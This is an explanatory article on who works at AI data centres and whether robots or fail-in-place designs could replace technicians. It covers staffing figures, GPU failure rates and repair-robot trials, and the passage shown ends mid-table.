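# Will AI data centres still need people to guard, repair and power them?

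## What work do people do at an AI data centre today?

An AI data centre is a building or campus of computers that train or run artificial intelligence models. It has its own power distribution, cooling and security. A large data centre can use 100 megawatts of electricity or more, and the biggest AI campuses now under construction will use over 1,000. By comparison, a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. The computers run without anyone in the room, but people control who comes in, replace and recable the machines, and keep the power and cooling running. How long people will keep doing this work depends on what each job involves.

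A data centre's ownership determines who employs its workers. In a hyperscale data centre, one large technology company, such as Google or Meta, fills the whole building. In a colocation data centre, an operator supplies space, power, cooling and security, and tenants install their own computers and send their own staff to look after them. With outside contractors, people from three employers may work in the same building. This is one reason published staff counts differ so much.

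### From the fence to the server

Guards staff the gate, check badges and vehicles, watch the cameras and walk the fence. JLARC lists them among the contract workers. Someone at reception checks each visitor against a list, and someone else must escort the visitor until the job is done. Escorting takes up skilled workers' time. IamExpat's *Critical Environment Electrical Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for three engineers at a Dutch site, lists it first among their duties.

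Logistics staff receive shipments of computers at a loading dock and keep the stock of spare parts. The computers sit in racks, metal cabinets that can weigh thousands of pounds when full. At Meta's new campus in Kuna, Idaho, robots carry the racks from the delivery area to their places, according to KIVI-TV's *Inside Meta’s new Kuna data center built for AI*. One computer hall there covers 35,000 square feet, holds 1,600 racks and is about 85 degrees Fahrenheit (29 Celsius).

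The people who work in the halls are technicians, who install, reseat, replace and recable the computing hardware. (Reseating a part means pulling it out and pushing it back in, which fixes many faults.) IamExpat's *Data Centre Technician* (2026) lists the duties as laying and labelling power and network cables, starting up and shutting down hardware, swapping equipment, stripping out old cable, and checking that the inventory matches the machines in the room. The employer asks for a school diploma and about a year's experience, and the technician follows written checklists under a lead. Technicians would have plenty to do even if nothing broke, because equipment is replaced regularly. JLARC gives the usual life of the computer equipment as five years, so a hall the size of Meta's in Kuna replaces about 320 racks a year, an average of about six a week.

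Almost all the electricity that enters a hall leaves it as heat. In Kuna's two main buildings, water carries the heat to dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans, and then returns to the servers. Facilities engineers operate and maintain this cooling plant and the building's electrical plant. The senior mechanical post in IamExpat's *Critical Environment Mechanical Engineer* (2026) covers cooling, fire protection and fuel. Its holder writes the emergency procedures, supervises dangerous jobs and investigates failures. Cooling failures can be expensive. Early in 2026, winter weather disabled liquid-cooling machinery at a flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, and buildings there went offline for days, according to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*.

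Power arrives over a high-voltage line at a substation, passes through transformers that lower the voltage, and reaches the switchgear, the cabinets of breakers that route current and cut it off in a fault. Between the switchgear and the racks, the power passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries power the racks if the grid fails, for the short time the backup generators need to start. The electrical engineers in the Dutch advertisement log temperatures, voltages and currents on daily rounds, service the battery systems every quarter and every year, recalibrate sensors, and switch on power to new cabinets. JLARC counts hundreds of electrical and mechanical components in a data centre that wear out and need replacing.

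Engineers spend much of their shift checking equipment by sight, smell and touch. James Waddy, a lead engineer at a million-square-foot site in Ashburn, Virginia, walks 30,000 steps a day, according to Hindustan Times' *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers*. He sniffs for overheating equipment, feels tubes for cracks and looks for broken transformers. His employer, the colocation company Digital Realty, estimates that its data centres run 99.999% of the time and now aims for 99.9999%, which would cut the yearly outage from about six minutes to 30 seconds. Engineers can't make repairs that quickly, so spare equipment has to take over automatically, and their job is to get the spare working again before a second fault occurs.

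Fewer people work at night than during the day. The Uptime Institute, a research and standards body for the industry, describes one extremely large site where technicians trained as generalists work 12-hour shifts and provide emergency cover. More engineers work a separate eight-hour day shift on customers' projects. Outside firms do all the preventive maintenance there, and the technicians escort them.

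### Four senses of "needed"

AI data centres need all of these people today, though for different reasons, and the word "needed" covers at least four claims.

People may do a task because machines cannot. If no robot can follow a loose cable through a crowded rack, a technician has to, whatever the wage. In other cases a machine could do the task but a person does it more cheaply, which may change as prices do. Other tasks need a person because a law, an insurer or a customer requires one. The advertisement for the mechanical engineer lists maintenance to statutory and regulatory standards. In Hi-Network's *Automation won't resolve the data center staffing crisis, at least not yet*, Chris Napier, a vice president at the data-centre operator CyrusOne, says large data centres are "contractually" always going to require hands-on work around the clock. "Always" seems too strong, since the parties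 to a contract can rewrite it. Finally, owners or the public may want a person there as a check, to notice that something is wrong and refuse to go along with it, or to open a breaker by hand.

One of these needs can end while another remains. A cheap and capable robot would end the need for a technician in terms of ability and cost, but it would not change the customer's contract. The wish for a human check could even grow as the machines improve, because somebody might want to stop a system that can run the whole site. The question of whether AI data centres will still need people therefore has four answers, which may change decades apart, and two forecasters who appear to disagree may only be using "need" differently.

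### What it takes to fill one post

A guard post is a single security position that must be filled at every hour. A week has 168 hours and an employee works 40 of them, so one post takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, not counting holiday cover. Nearly all the staff counts depend on this calculation.

Leave raises the number of people needed to staff one post around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 of them. The Dutch employer offers 27 days off (216 hours), including public holidays, which leaves 1,864 hours per employee, so the post needs 4.7 people. Another 13 days for sickness and training, a plausible assumption, would reduce each employee's time at the post to 1,760 hours and raise the requirement to 4.98 people, or about five. The same calculation applies to a control-room engineer or a night technician. Longer shifts don't change the result,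 since the number of hours in the year stays the same.

Fifty employees would therefore fill only ten positions if they all worked the rota. Some of them work only days, so fewer than ten are present at three in the morning.

### How many people work there

Industry representatives told JLARC staff that a typical 250,000-square-foot data-centre building may have about 50 full-time workers. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centres. About half work directly for the data-centre company or, in colocation, for the tenant, as facility managers, engineers, technicians and maintenance staff. The other half are contractors who work full-time at the site, including electricians, pipefitters and guards. JLARC estimated that Virginia had just over 8,000 such jobs in the 2023 fiscal year.

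JLARC's figure of 50 is an estimate from interviews, not a payroll count, but other figures are close to it. County documents list 480 jobs for a developer's 10 to 12 planned buildings in Guadalupe County, Texas, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026), which works out to 40 to 48 per building. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* gives actual staffing for 2022, when Kurt Bogle of NTT Global Data Centers oversaw about 150 staff in seven buildings, or about 21 per building. Bogle ran facilities operations, so guards and tenants' technicians were probably on other payrolls, and 21 is then close to the directly employed half of JLARC's 50. Meta's sites appear to have fewer workers for their size. Its Kuna campus supports just over 75 operational jobs in more than 750,000 square feet, and the Missouri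 Governor's Office announced up to 100 jobs for a Meta site of nearly a million square feet in Kansas City. Both work out to about one worker per 10,000 square feet, half JLARC's density. If Meta's figures exclude contractors, the difference disappears, but neither source makes clear whether they do.

*Data Centers and the Local Workforce* (2026), by Lightcast, a company that sells labour-market data, draws on several economic reports to give a range of 50 to 400 permanent staff per data centre. The range may be this wide because "a data center" can mean one building or a campus of eight. At JLARC's staffing level of 50 per building, eight buildings would employ 400.

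The staffing ratio, meaning permanent on-site workers (including contractors) per megawatt of computing capacity, is a better measure for AI than workers per unit of floor area, because AI hardware uses far more power per square foot. Rumage (2026), in *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job*, gives Google's new Kansas City campus 200 permanent full-time jobs and 500 megawatts, or 0.4 workers per megawatt. Both figures are uncertain. The 500 megawatts are the most the campus could require, including cooling, so the ratio per megawatt of computing alone would be somewhat higher. But Axios' *Google confirms $10B Project Mica in KC* (2026) notes that project materials mention nearly 700 megawatts of supply, which would lower the ratio to 0.29. If the 200 jobs are only Google's own employees, and the campus has the same proportion of contractors as in Virginia, the original 0.4 would double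 to 0.8.

The number of jobs at the Abilene campus is harder to establish, because people cite at least four different figures. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

The lowest job figure is 57, which Bloomberg (2025) found in city documents as the minimum number of full-time positions the project must create. This figure appears to predate the AI project, since CryptoNewz (2021) reported 57 jobs for a bitcoin-mining campus planned for the same land, starting at 200 megawatts. A later tax agreement requires the developers to create 357 jobs, according to Business Insider's *Crusoe's Project Stargate data center tax break in Abilene, Texas* (2025). Texas Standard reported about 300, roughly as many as at a Walmart supercentre, and the 357 may be the sum of 57 and 300. Oracle (2025) promises nearly 1,700 on-site jobs in a fact sheet.

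Oracle's figure of 1,700 workers covers "the campus and nearby expansion", but in March 2026 The Business Times reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion and that Meta was considering it instead. The committed campus has eight buildings and about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. The expansion would have brought it to between 1.8 and 2 gigawatts. Because the 1,700 workers belong to the larger site, dividing them by 1.2 gigawatts would overstate the number of workers per gigawatt by half or more.

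| Site and figure | Permanent workers | Megawatts | Workers per megawatt | Source of the job figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average small data centre | 30 | 2 to 5 | 6 to 15 | Rumage |
| Google, Kansas City | 200 | 500 | 0.4 | Rumage |
| Abilene, original minimum | 57 | 1,200 | 0.05 | Bloomberg |
| Abilene, local report | 300 | 1,200 | 0.25 | Texas Standard |
| Abilene, tax agreement | 357 | 1,200 | 0.3 | Business Insider |
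| Abilene with expansion | 1,700 | 1,800 to 2,000 | 0.85 to 0.94 | Oracle |
| Stargate, Wisconsin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | Rumage |

The steep fall from the first row to the rest comes largely from the minimum staff that any site needs. Even a very small site must have a guard, an engineer and a technician within reach at night, and it takes thirty workers to fill about six positions around the clock. Larger campuses spread this minimum over more power, since the number of gates, for example, does not grow in proportion to a campus's power.

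Oracle's general claim is larger than those next to it in the table. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, writes that its sites typically have more than a thousand workers "as operations begin, grow, and evolve over time", but gives no date. He reasonably includes technicians, facilities engineers, security and logistics. But Oracle's fact sheet lists 1,500 jobs for a four-building campus in New Mexico and 1,600 for a ten-building campus in Texas. Because these figures differ so little despite the difference in campus size, they look more like planning figures than counts. Some of the excess may be real, since both campuses will have their own gas-fired power plants, which need operators, and a site still installing hardware needs more technicians than a finished one. For a gigawatt campus, a ratio between 0.25 and 1 is therefore about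 as precise as the evidence allows, and only counting the people with site badges a year or two after completion would narrow it.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

Companies cite job numbers when they ask local governments for something. Amazon Web Services sought property tax rebates of up to 90% for 30 years from a Texas county where, a commissioner recalled, it had promised a lot of jobs, according to CBS News' *Data center developer tried to "razzle dazzle" while sharing few specifics*. Officials who have won a project also like to cite large numbers. In 2024, the Missouri Governor's Office credited Google's first Kansas City data centre with ["supporting up to 1,300 jobs"](#). "Supporting" can include many indirect jobs. In another announcement, the same office counted nearly nine further local jobs for every direct one.

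The figure of 1,300 in the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Parson Announces Google's Selection of Kansas City for New Data Center* (2024) is therefore not comparable to JLARC's figure of 50 as a count of people on a site.

Developers who sign tax agreements want job targets they are sure to meet, so the figures in those contracts are minimums. WTAW's *Bryan City Council Approves A Tax Abatement Agreement With The New Owner* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the city of Bryan, Texas, approved a tax abatement for a $298 million data centre with a minimum of five full-time employees. Opponents of a project can then quote the minimum as if it were a forecast, which is roughly what happened with the figure of 57 in Abilene.

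Both sides can cite the same study. JLARC's consultants estimated that the industry provides 74,000 jobs in Virginia, and a handout on the website of the Minnesota House of Representatives gives legislators only that number. About 59,000 of those jobs belong to the construction phase. Only 4,400 are direct operations jobs, excluding contractors, which is roughly consistent with JLARC's figure of 8,000 for employees and contractors together. A policy brief from George Mason University (2026) calls it misleading to rely on either the total or the operations figure while hiding the other. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) reports 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia in 2024, about six times JLARC's 8,000. One year's growth cannot explain that gap, and neither can construction, because PwC counts jobs from capital spending as indirect. Its direct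 category probably includes office staff at data-processing and hosting companies, most of whom do no hands-on work with servers.

### Six engineers for sixty

Automation should be reducing these staff numbers. One consultant has claimed that six engineers now do the work that 60 used to do, but no one has supplied the site, date and list of duties needed to check this.

The claimed tenfold saving in engineers is also hard to reconcile with how a single data centre is staffed. Sixty engineers would outnumber the entire workforce of JLARC's typical site, including guards, while six are only enough to keep one on duty around the clock and add a second on day shifts. The claim is more believable for people who watch alarms and restart machines remotely, since one team can look after many sites. Remote work is still uncommon but growing. Lightcast found that 10.2% of postings for data-centre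 technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6.7% in 2022. Michael Gale, the marketing chief of the software company EnterpriseDB, told IT Brew (2026) that data centres are now mostly automated under human supervision, but that operators cannot hire enough people to manage them. That shortage would be surprising if operators needed only a tenth as many engineers, even in an industry growing this fast.

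## Can robots do the repairs?

A worker can restart a computer from another continent, but replacing a broken part still requires someone in the room. A data centre could do without technicians only if robots took over that work, or if its owner could tolerate leaving broken hardware in place. The robots' workload would depend on how often hardware breaks and how many faults software can fix.

### What breaks

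Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. The computers that hold them, called servers, usually have eight each. Thousands of servers work together to train a large model and keep exchanging results, so a single fault can halt all of them. Training then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

Meta published the best-known count of these faults. While it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops, and the memory attached to GPUs caused another 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and power supplies only three. (The printed share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

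Two years later the mix of causes had changed. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classify 678 interruptions of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The share caused by faulty GPUs had fallen to 7.4%, because Meta had fixed some specific faults and was quicker to take misbehaving GPUs out of service. Memory was now the largest cause, at 22.9%. Devices on the servers' internal connections had risen from a negligible share to 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in solid-state drives. Switches and cables caused 5.3%. A robot built for the most common repair of 2024 would therefore have addressed a much smaller share of interruptions by 2026.

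Counts of interruptions also miss part of a technician's work. A server normally has more power supplies than it needs, so one can fail without stopping the job, but somebody still has to replace it. Meta's counts are a poor guide to how often cooling systems will leak. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but the H100 servers that Meta used for Llama 3 are usually air-cooled, whereas the newest racks pipe liquid to the chips through hoses and couplings that can leak.

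### Which faults need hands

Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times during the 54 days of Llama 3 training. That figure covers interventions to keep the job running, so more than three parts may have needed replacing. In the system Salpekar and colleagues describe, software finds the faulty server, swaps in a standby and restarts the job, so the faulty server can wait for a technician.

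Software has become good at finding faulty servers. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test their diagnostic tool, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. People still have to investigate when a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. These faults caused 37 of Meta's interruptions, all from seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). But engineers can do most of this work from a desk.

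Many faults go away without anyone touching the hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. It lists seven GPU error codes, none of which calls for a physical repair as the first response. For some, restarting the program is enough. Others require resetting the GPU or, when a server can no longer detect one of its GPUs, rebooting the server. Yet three of the 63 servers accounted for over half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Those three may well have physical defects that no reset can fix, although Lablup says operators also excluded servers for being slow or as a precaution.

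Published estimates of the share of faults that a restart can fix vary widely. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from training failures, cites 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining faults needed a reset, a repair or a replacement. A reset doesn't require anyone to handle the hardware, so at most 77.3% of faults in the first case and 27% in the second needed a visit.

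A cluster of 100,000 GPUs makes the scale easier to see. At the Llama 3 rate it would suffer 419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) interruptions a day, or about 47. Other data give different answers:

| Source | Basis | Interruptions a day on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
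| Lablup | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 80 |

The first and last rows come from the same paper. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and the extra network equipment may explain part of the difference. With so many links, failures are frequent even if each link is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if each link from a server to its switch lasted five years on average, a cluster this size would have its first link failure within half an hour.

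One much larger figure doesn't belong in the table. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a ByteDance system with 9,600 GPUs. That would be about 425 a day, compared with four or five at the Llama 3 rate. Such a high rate seems inconsistent with the 97% of time that the system reportedly spent on useful training. The total probably covers many separate jobs.

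If restarts fix 73% of the 47 daily failures, 13 a day remain that may need a visit. If restarts fix only 22.7%, 36 remain. As a check, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate refers to servers, a cluster of 12,500 would have 8 to 21 failures a day. The range is therefore roughly 8 to 36 visits a day, but the top figure is too high because it includes resets.

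If each visit takes one to two hours, including fetching the part and testing the repair, the work comes to between 8 and 72 hours a day. At 1,760 working hours a year per technician, the allowance used earlier for a round-the-clock post, that requires 2 to 15 technicians. Keeping one technician on site at all hours takes five, so the realistic range is 5 to 15, and perhaps twice that if repeat visits and faults that never stopped a job are included. Installing new racks and cables would require additional labour.

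If robots took three times as long but worked 20 hours a day, 2 to 11 of them could do the same repairs. In practice an operator would need more, because a robot in one building can't fix a server in another.

### Replacing a transceiver, step by step

An optical transceiver is a finger-sized plug at each end of a fibre cable that converts between electrical signals and light. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians at Microsoft deal with a link that has failed or keeps cutting out. On the first report, a technician unplugs the transceiver and plugs it back in, which restarts it and can improve a corroded contact. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre, because dirt there is a common cause of faults. The technician then replaces the transceiver and eventually the cable. Replacing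 the cable usually means laying new fibre in the channels beside and above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch. A repair usually takes days, or hours if it is urgent.

A robot attempting the same job first has to find the part. The network software can supply the port number, but the port may be hidden behind cables. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that thin cables that bend and overlap make it harder for a robot to see its target and plan a movement towards it. Parts also vary. Some fibre connectors have ends cut at an eight-degree angle and others don't, and a large cloud company uses many types.

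Gripping is difficult because fingers, human or mechanical, barely fit between the cables. Microsoft's researchers built a thin gripper that slides between the cables, eases them apart and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab without pressing on the fibre. Microsoft's *CRAFT*, a web page about the company's robotics group, describes a tool modelled on chopsticks that opens a gap in the cables while a second arm inserts the transceiver. Pulling a transceiver out is also risky, because merely moving a neighbouring fibre can make it lose data. A careless repair can therefore cause new faults, as happens with human technicians too. A robot might eventually do better than a person at avoiding this, because its control software can work out which cables it will touch and move their traffic elsewhere before the repair starts.

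A robot needs a sense of touch to insert the new part, because the fit is tight and the arm has to feel for the opening. In a laboratory demonstration, Microsoft's robots removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, a recent AI system. The company reports a "high success rate" for these insertions, but data centre operators need the actual number. A robot that inserted each connector correctly 99% of the time would get through 100 connectors without a mistake only 37% of the time.

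A repair isn't finished until someone has checked it. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), a standard test for robots, sensibly counts an attempt only if the cable is fully seated and no other cable has been harmed. The robot must either move a cable to the next port, or unplug one, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. But the test board measures only 25 by 34 centimetres, and its ports take simpler plugs than the multi-fibre connectors that Microsoft's technicians find hard to clean. Checking that a connector is clean is also harder than brushing it.

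Microsoft has a separate machine for cleaning fibre. It detaches the fibre, photographs the ends, cleans them and puts everything back together in a few minutes. It inspects eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, and alerts a person to help when it can't confirm that they are clean. Together with the gripping robot, it can handle reseating, cleaning and, in principle, swapping the transceiver for a spare. The researchers did not cover laying new fibre.

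### Robots on trial

Meta has brought robots like these into working data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, a pair of two-armed robots from the start-up Watney Robotics have practised cabling at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa. An arm made by Kinova switches servers off and on. At the Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, Meta is trying out ABB machines that reseat components. Each machine has four wheels and a six-jointed arm, according to Techstrong IT. A much simpler device presses the power button on a Mac Mini on remote command.

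The results so far are modest. The Watney robots work under supervision and more slowly than technicians. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines it most wants to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

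Robots' slowness may matter less than it seems, because when a repair takes days, most of that time is spent waiting for a technician. A robot already parked in the row could start at once. With 36 faulty servers a day and a three-day wait, 108 of the 12,500 servers in the example would be idle at any time, or nearly 1% of the cluster. Cutting the wait to a few hours would keep most of those servers running, which gives operators a reason to want robots even if they never save money on wages.

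One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Other outlets broadened the claim. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* has "up to 80% of human workload" in its headline and 80% of technicians in its summary. The worker's estimate is believable for someone who spends most of the day on cables, but it can't apply to repairs as a whole, because switches and cables caused only 5 to 8% of the interruptions in Meta's two counts. It is also one person's guess about a machine that doesn't yet work well, and Techstrong IT notes that it isn't an official Meta projection.

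If robots took over 80% of the work at a site with 15 technicians, the remaining work would occupy three people. But the site would still need five if it wanted someone available at every hour.

Meta replies that it needs more skilled workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. It probably does need them while it is building so fast, but that doesn't answer the worker, because electricians and plumbers don't swap network cables. Robots could reduce the number of technicians per building even if Meta's total workforce grew.

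Google is further from showing results. At the Open Compute Project's 2024 summit on data-centre hardware, a representative said the company was testing robots for data-centre work, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026).

The robots in regular use mostly carry and count things. Meta's rack carriers and inventory robots now operate at several sites. The carriers grew out of motorised warehouse carts that can move a loaded rack weighing up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. The inventory robots struggle with corners and loose cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. Workers sometimes have to move them between buildings. *Robotics In Data Centers*, by the consultancy Forrester, also lists hard-drive replacement and lifting servers out of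 cooling tanks, but it describes the industry in general and gives no site or date, so the claim is hard to check.

Watney's job advertisements give a mixed picture of how independent its robots are. In one, Watney says its machines are "actively deployed" with the world's largest data-centre companies. In another, it describes itself as growing from prototypes to production fleets and seeks a manager for teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Watney calls this a "critical human-in-the-loop layer". With teleoperation, the technician no longer has to be in the building, but a person still does the work. The saving depends on how many robots one operator can look after, and Watney's advertisements don't include that figure.

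Hong and colleagues place data centres on a scale from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where every repair happens without supervision. At Level 2, robots perform specialised tasks under supervision or by teleoperation, and Meta's trials seem to be at about this level. The researchers expect the later steps to be easier than reaching Level 2, which seems optimistic. They adapted their scale from one for self-driving cars, where removing the supervisor has proved very hard because the supervisor handles the rare cases that the machine can't.

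In 2021 the research firm Gartner forecast that half of cloud data centres would use advanced robots by 2025. If self-driving carts count as advanced robots, the forecast is hard to judge without a census of data centres. It was clearly wrong for repair robots. In August 2026 one of the world's largest data-centre owners was still supervising two cabling robots at one campus.

### Racks built for robots

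Today's racks are designed for human hands, and robots would find repairs much easier if manufacturers changed them. A robot-ready rack would have few types of connector, handles that a simple gripper can hold, and markings that a camera can read. A server could also connect at the back as it slides into its slot, so the robot wouldn't have to handle cables. Racks built to Open Compute designs already supply power this way, through a metal bar. Data and coolant connections are harder because they need more precise alignment and, for coolant, a coupling that doesn't drip.

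Microsoft designed Project Silica, a prototype archive that stores data on pieces of glass, for robots from the start. Small robots carry the glass between the shelves and the devices that read and write it. They always handle the same kind of object, so they need little dexterity. A server hall is much less uniform, but operators replace its equipment about every five years, which gives them regular chances to simplify it.

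Engineers disagree about whether to change the racks or build robots that can work with existing ones. Microsoft's researchers favour small machines, each designed for a narrow task and installed in a row or hall. The machines share parts, which keeps them cheap, and can reach places too high for a person. The researchers don't think a human shape suits most of the work, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers*.

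Hyperscale Data, which has a campus in Michigan, plans to buy 143 humanoid robots for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each, according to Humanoid Guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment*. The first 30 were in production, with assembly due in the third quarter of 2026. Humanoids can use the existing aisles, doors and tools, which is an advantage in an old building. But so far this is only a plan to buy robots, and replacing a transceiver is harder than moving through the building.

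Redesign is also difficult. In a colocation data centre the tenants choose their equipment, so the operator can't impose a standard rack. Designers also keep packing more computing and cable into each rack, which made the GB300 too difficult for Meta's robots. Hong and colleagues expect that halls without people could eventually be denser still, because nobody would need room to walk. But technicians then couldn't get into the aisle to help when a robot broke down.

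### Who repairs the robots?

At present, people do the repairs. Watney wants technicians with at least two years of electromechanical experience to build and maintain its robots, and it offers them a career path up to deployment manager. A robot fleet therefore replaces some repair work with the work of maintaining robots. If Hyperscale's 143 humanoids each worked 95% of the time, about seven would be out of action at any moment. The fleet saves labour only if it does far more repair work than it requires.

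*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the most detailed plan for robots that repair each other. It is a design study for data centres in space, where technicians can't easily go. The robots' joints, cameras and controllers are standard modules that can be removed. Mobile robots bring parts to fixed arms, and the fixed arms repair the mobile robots. Each area keeps at least one complete spare robot or an equivalent set of parts, and rails and winches work even when the power has failed. If that is not enough, a visiting spacecraft replaces the whole set of robots, and human intervention is the last resort.

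The study also calculates how reliable such a group could be. Suppose that there are four robots, that each works 95% of the time, and that any two are enough for critical repairs. The group fails only when three or four are broken at once:

4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005

Two or more robots would therefore be available 99.95% of the time, leaving too few for about four hours a year. This calculation assumes that robots fail independently, but the study calls the result optimistic because they share software, rails and power. If a bad software update or another shared fault stopped all four robots for 1% of the year, there would be too few for about 92 hours instead of four.

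Backup robots of a different design would reduce that risk, but they would need a second set of spare parts and software. That may be worthwhile in orbit, where a human visit requires a rocket. On the ground, a technician can drive to the site, so an operator has much less reason to build all those layers.

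## Can a data centre be built so that nobody has to repair it?

An operator that can't get a robot to do a repair may be able to skip the repair. Under a policy that engineers call "fail in place", the operator installs more machines than it needs, leaves broken ones where they are and uses software to route jobs around them. It replaces the whole unit, which could be a rack, a sealed vessel or a satellite, at the end of the unit's life. *Modelling Resilience in Cloud-Scale Data Centres* (2011), which predates the AI boom, described leaving failed components in position and replacing entire racks once several of their servers had failed.

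Fail in place goes further than lights-out operation, in which nobody is routinely on site but people still come to make repairs. HP announced plans for lights-out data centres in 2006, and five years later AOL said it had a small one with no staff, according to Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* EdgeConneX has built regional data centres that can run unmanned, but it sends people when something needs attention.

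### How much computing the owner loses

Suppose that a constant share f of the working machines fails each year and nobody repairs them. The share still working after t years is

e^(−ft)

The average over the whole period matters more to the owner, because a machine that fails in its last month has already done nearly all its work. That average is

(1 − e^(−ft)) ÷ (ft)

If 9% of the machines fail each year and nobody repairs them, about 70% still work after four years. On average, 84% are working over that period, so the owner loses 16% of the computing time.

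The 9% annual rate comes from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of orbital data centres by the research group Forethought, which took the figure from Meta's Llama 3 training run. It matches the rate of GPU and memory faults in that run, but it is probably too high as a rate of permanent failure, because restarts fix some faults. If they fix between 22.7% and 73%, the range in the studies cited earlier, the rate falls to between 7% and 2.4% a year, and the loss over four years falls to between 13% and 5%. The formula also assumes that machines fail at the same rate at every age, but electronics often fail more when they are new or worn out.

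### Lost hardware against technicians' pay

Forethought puts the computing hardware for one gigawatt at $25.6 billion. Losing 16% of its working life is therefore worth about $4.1 billion.

The technicians who could prevent that loss cost far less. If a rack of 72 GPUs uses 120 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs about 600,000 GPUs. At 30 technicians per 100,000 GPUs, the top of the earlier estimate, they would need 180 technicians. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, including benefits, they would cost $108 million over four years, or about 2.6% of the loss. Even 1,000 workers, the top of the earlier range for a gigawatt campus's entire staff, would cost $600 million over the same period. A staff of 1,000 is a high estimate, since Data Centre Magazine reports that Microsoft expects "hundreds" of permanent roles from a campus investment of about two gigawatts.

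This comparison makes repair look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of parts. If every failure required new hardware at full price, four years of replacements would cost 36% of the original $25.6 billion, or $9.2 billion. That is more than the $4.1 billion of computing they would recover, although the newest replacements would still have some life left. Including technicians' pay, a repair saves money if the part costs less than about 43% of the price of the hardware it restores. Reseating a card requires only labour, and a transceiver or power supply costs a small fraction of the price of a server.

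Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on the machine's age. If a machine has a four-year life, replacing a part that costs a quarter of its price makes sense in the first three years but not in the last. An operator might therefore repair newer machines and leave older ones in place when they fail.

None of this gives an owner much reason to abandon repairs, human or robotic, just to save on wages. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes software for diagnosing broken servers, stresses that faster repairs reduce downtime, which makes more machines available to customers and reduces spending on spare capacity.

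Repairs don't have to be immediate, though. If a crew came at regular intervals and fixed everything, the average loss would be about half the failures that accumulate between visits. At a failure rate of 9% a year, quarterly visits would mean losing 1.1% of the computing, worth $290 million over four years at a gigawatt site. Weekly visits would reduce the loss to less than 0.1%, or $22 million. A small data centre could therefore manage without resident technicians and have little hardware sitting idle. But a gigawatt site would have about 150 GPU and memory faults a day at this rate, so it would need a crew there almost all the time.

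### When one part disables many machines

The 16% loss assumes that a dead GPU costs the owner only that GPU. Today's practice is often to take the whole server out of service, which is reasonable when a technician will soon fix it. Without repairs, the results are very different:

| What one dead GPU puts out of service | Units working after four years | Computing time lost |
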